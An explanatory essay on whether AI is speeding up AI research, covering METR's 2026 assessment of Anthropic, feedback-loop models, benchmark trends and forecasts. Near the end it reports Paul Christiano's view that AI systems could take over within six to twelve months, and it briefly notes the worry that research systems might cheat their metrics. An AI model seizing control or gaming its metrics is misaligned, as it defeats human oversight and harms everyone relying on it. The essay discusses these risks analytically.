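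In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, quantifies the effect of delay using a reproduction number, an idea from the study of epidemics. The number compares how much an improvement in AI boosts later research with how fast research gets harder. If it is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations, and if it is below 1, the effects fade. Cunningham and colleagues use a similar test for the strength of the loop.

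An improvement in AI speeds up research only after developers have tested it, built it into a new model and put that model to work. However many researchers and chips a company has, the extra progress from an improvement can grow no faster than

ln(reproduction number) / delay

If the delay is half a year, the extra progress doubles at most once every half-year when the reproduction number is 2, and at most once every 1.9 years when it is 1.2. Hiring more researchers does not change these minimum doubling times, but halving the delay would halve them.

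Burtsev simulates several strengths of feedback, all with a half-year delay. The table shows how long AI takes in each case to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence, and superintelligence. Burtsev places AGI halfway to the limit of current methods and superintelligence 80 percent of the way.

| Feedback from AI to research | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
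|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| Too weak to sustain itself | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Just strong enough for a time | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Strong | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the 24 years in the first row to fit surveys of expert opinion. The table shows that feedback too weak for a runaway can still bring superintelligence about 22 years closer, but it is not a forecast, because nobody has measured the strength of the feedback or how quickly research gets harder. In every simulation, the reproduction number eventually falls below 1 because research gets harder as AI nears the limit of current methods. A new method could raise that limit and start another burst of acceleration.

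The loop can also run through several companies. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's published ideas. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined number is 1.1. Improvements may take longer to pass between companies than within one, though, which would slow the acceleration.

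### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

In other sciences, AI seems to be moving the slow step from having ideas to testing them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day. On average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, and they spent most of that time on more research. Nearly half also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with one of the study's leaders.

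If a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and AI raises the number of new ones from ten to thirty, the backlog grows by twenty every month. Progress may still speed up if the scientists can tell which ten are the most promising. If they choose badly, the extra ideas help little, as drug companies found with their extra candidates.

Scientists also spend some of the time AI saves them checking its output, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Scientific American's article on the same study, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall), adds that AI helps less in the laboratory.

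The survey recorded scientists' own impressions, which may be wrong about both the hours and the backlog. Most of the people who ran it work for a company that sells AI, but that gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate a bottleneck. In *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI researchers Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found a similar concentration of AI use in desk work. They analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT, and reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Even so, 98 percent of the scientists who answered the OpenAI survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

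Speeding up desk work alone may not shorten a project much. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives the example of a project in which reading the literature and forming a hypothesis take 5 percent of the time. Doing both a hundred times as fast saves less than 5 percent of the total. But the slow steps can be shortened too. The same article describes a startup, Capable, that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Drug design is only one of the six parts of its system, which also include rapid chemical synthesis and tests on cells and mice, so the company gained much of its speed by redesigning the laboratory.

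*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up some fields much more than others, depending on how quickly each can check results. Mathematicians have already removed much of this bottleneck with Lean, software that can confirm a proof without an experiment. A clinical trial testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years, and AI can at most help doctors find suitable patients sooner.

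AI research lies between these extremes. Its experiments run on computers rather than on patients or chemicals, so AI systems can start them and read the results without human help. But testing whether a new training method works in a large model still requires training one, and a proof checker cannot replace that.

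## Whether AI progress is speeding up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that is easy to judge. If slow experiments and a shortage of computing power were already holding AI research back, progress at the leading laboratories should be steady or slowing down, not speeding up. Most of the argument since then has been about what caused the change and whether it will last.

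### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

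The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, gives the later rate as 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that, if computing power stays the same, each additional point on Epoch's index takes about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency, and these increases compound. If a point on Anthropic's index is worth as much, a gain of 15 points is equivalent to making the algorithms about eight times as efficient, and a gain of 29 points to making them almost 60 times as efficient. Anthropic was also using more computing power, so its algorithms did not have to improve by that much.

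The estimate depends on the data and method. METR got between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old rate when it analysed the scores in other reasonable ways, and 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. It offered two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the comparison understates its progress. METR's staff said they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

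Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR disclosed that the company had removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but it said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

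Anthropic had also described its progress more cautiously in public than in private. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it said in a public report in August that AI was greatly speeding up its research, though by less than a factor of two. In the report's private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the real speed-up might well be larger. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

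That threshold is twice the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to its research, with AI as a plausible cause of the speedup. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

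METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thought causes other than AI had probably mattered more when the speed-up began in late 2025. If the guess is right, without AI's help Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute could not explain the speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck likely to prevent more acceleration over the next year.

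For AI to double the pace of progress, it must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence. The calculation runs as follows:

1. A model's abilities depend on better algorithms and on computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.
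2. Better algorithms depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power grows as before, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to keep up the new pace. Cotra guesses that researchers now need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

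Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's result. Such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and objected to its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's own research had already shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

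Cotra's second step assumes that Anthropic did not speed up the growth of its computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did, because researchers who produce more ideas need more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses the formula

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

To make software progress three times as fast with the same computing power, a company needs about 7.4 times as much labour. If it also triples its computing power, it needs only three times as much labour. Labour then accounts for 55 percent of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent. Tadepalli similarly concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half.

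AI may still have been the reason the company wanted the extra chips. But a software intelligence explosion has to happen on fixed hardware, so any acceleration that came from buying chips is not evidence that such an explosion could happen.

### The Epoch index and a change of leader

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the industry's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra held the record at 169 until 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The new model scored 174, above the earlier trend, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. At 14 points a year, a gain of five points would take a little over four months.

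One high score is weak evidence of a new trend, because records come in jumps whenever a company releases a strong model. Six days later, Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. This second result makes a fluke less likely but is little help in predicting how fast scores will rise.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that the recent acceleration is new. The best scores had already begun to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's models began improving faster then, but Anthropic's did not until late 2025, when their pace also doubled. The two doublings look much alike, with a sudden change followed by a roughly straight line. If AI help had caused a further doubling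 across the industry, progress should now be four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has doubled its pace only once. Anthropic may just have adopted the same method later.

This explanation fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, and the figure of 1.4 that METR found when it included other developers. It conflicts with METR's judgement that AI now drives most of the acceleration, but the evidence for that judgement is not public.

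The combined revenue of AI companies can accelerate even when each company grows at a constant rate, if a faster-growing company overtakes the leader. Todd describes this effect in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company earns 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

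Another sceptical reading attributes the change to a single model family, Anthropic's Mythos, which is more capable than the Opus models that were previously the company's largest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress afterwards. The unreleased models that METR included do not fit this pattern, and adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. When dprkay fitted the data with both a jump and a new slope, leaving out the smaller Sonnet models, the new slope was still 1.63 times the old one. However, there are so few models that several lines fit about equally well.

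### Three futures that fit the same year

Even perfect data for one year could not show what comes next. The table gives the points gained under three patterns that each follow an old pace of 15 points a year and reach 29 points after one year. In the one-time jump, models gain 14 points at once and then continue at the old pace. In the steady case, they gain 29 points every year. In the third, the pace starts at 20 points a year and doubles every year.

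| Time since the change | One-time jump | Steady faster pace | Growing acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22 | 15 | 12 |
| 1 year | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 18 months | 37 | 44 | 53 |
| 2 years | 44 | 58 | 87 |
| 3 years | 59 | 87 | 202 |

A company releases only a few leading models a year, and small changes in the tests can move their scores by a point or more, so a steady pace is hard to tell from a growing one in the first year of a speed-up. The difference should be clear after 18 months. Anthropic's speed-up began around October 2025, so scores up to April 2027 should rule out at least one of these patterns.

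Cotra's third step makes the steady case less stable than it looks. In Jones's equation, a single increase in research effort speeds up progress only temporarily, because the faster pace uses up the easier improvements. If r is 1, a sevenfold increase in effort eventually makes software seven times as efficient as it would have been, and growth then returns to its old rate. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, a sevenfold gain in efficiency adds about 14 points on the index. Anthropic beat its old pace by that amount in a year, so a one-time boost could in principle account for the whole difference. Anthropic can keep gaining 29 points a year only if its research effort keeps growing faster than it used to.

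Scores alone cannot show where that extra effort comes from. If the pace rises only as fast as the company adds staff and chips, the acceleration depends on its budget. But improvements in AI are probably helping to produce further ones if the pace rises while staff and chips grow at the same rate as before. Distinguishing these cases requires yearly figures for staff, computing power for experiments and the amount of research that AI systems do. These figures make up much of what Anthropic regards as confidential. A company could also withhold its newest model from some research teams for a few months and compare their progress with the other teams' progress.

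### Test tasks and everyday work

Faster progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to the rest of a researcher's job. Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from each model's score on the Epoch index with the companies' internal figures, and found that the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure came from a page it had published on research acceleration, and Google's came from the model card, or technical summary, for Gemini 4 Argon.

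For the best model on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives a task length of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, so those estimates must be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. These ratios are larger than the ratios of 33 and 41 because they compare the companies' figures with the most capable model of the day rather than the matching one.

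Naam attributes the gap to tests that have clear-cut answers and leave out the vague requests, missing information and other difficulties of office work. METR is working on this problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Workplace figures have their own distortions. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If 15 percent are impossible, an AI system has to complete 94 percent of the rest to succeed on 80 percent overall. If more than 20 percent are impossible, no system can reach 80 percent. A system that is reliable only on 12-minute tasks can also be very useful for longer ones if a person can quickly spot its failures and ask it to try again.

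The gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, so AI systems may be getting better at well-specified tasks much faster than at other tasks. This possibility weakens the argument from METR's result to an intelligence explosion, because the skills that improve more slowly could become the bottleneck. It does not contradict the result itself, which covers only well-specified tasks and a company that Naam had little data on.

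### Rising spending and shrinking gains

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), published at the end of 2025, concluded that AI research was already running into diminishing returns. It compared yearly spending on AI R&D with progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on the test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Progress per dollar therefore fell by a factor of about 21.

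Most of that decline could come from the test itself, because no model can score more than 100 percent. Going from 50 to 66.1 percent removes about a third of a model's errors, and going from 88 to 91.6 percent removes 30 percent of them, though the second gain is less than a quarter as many points. The Epoch index avoids this problem by adding harder tests as models master the old ones, and by that measure the leading models improved faster after 2024 than before.

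El Louadi also drew a smooth line of AI progress from 2012 to 2025 and pointed out that it had no sudden bend. El Louadi calculated this line from the growth in training compute, not from measured results, using a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's errors from the computing power used to train it. Such a line cannot bend when algorithms start to improve faster, so it could not have shown an intelligence explosion.

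The paper's claim that nobody had observed a system repeatedly improving itself without people is better supported. That remained true at Anthropic in October 2026, where people still directed the research. But El Louadi expected each improvement to take less effort if an explosion were coming, and the growth equation does not require that. The paper's evidence therefore supports the view that AI research gets harder, which few people dispute, but does not show that r is below 1.

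### What researchers and forecasters expect

AI researchers disagreed along institutional lines before any of these measurements. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement in AI. Yet 16 of the interviews include technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

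Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Some of them acknowledged that people who believe in automated research tend to leave universities for the companies, and more sceptical participants pointed out that companies have investors to impress. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI.

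Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part in these interviews, so they cannot show what AI researchers in general believe. But the participants did say what would change their minds. One professor wanted to see an AI system write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, and a nonprofit researcher would look for a tenfold boost to AI researchers. A year later, AI had ported 535,000 lines of Bun in 11 days, and Anthropic's staff were reporting a twelvefold boost, though neither result exactly meets those conditions.

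*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how METR's assessment led several forecasters to expect faster progress. The safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In November he said that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

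Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics because it too has results that a computer can check. A stronger research system could then make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took about six years. The strongest objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) comes from a reader, Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a system cannot cheat. Patel answers that good measures already exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters a new video game, or whether it can work out general relativity from writings that end in 1700.

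Wu also asked where the training data would come from. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public data sets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the data improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other subjects. This is a fair answer for the first stage, but it is less convincing for later training, where a model may need to learn from specialists whose work can't be scored simply.

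Ege Erdil, whose estimate for computer chess put r below 1, remains more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, about a decade later than Patel's estimate. But Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

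The economist Noah Smith argues in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that AI could transform the world without an intelligence explosion. The slowest pattern in the table supports this. In that pattern, models make a one-time jump, then return to the old pace and gain another 30 points over the next two years. The best score rose by about the same amount, at 14 points a year, between September 2024 and November 2026, when Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.
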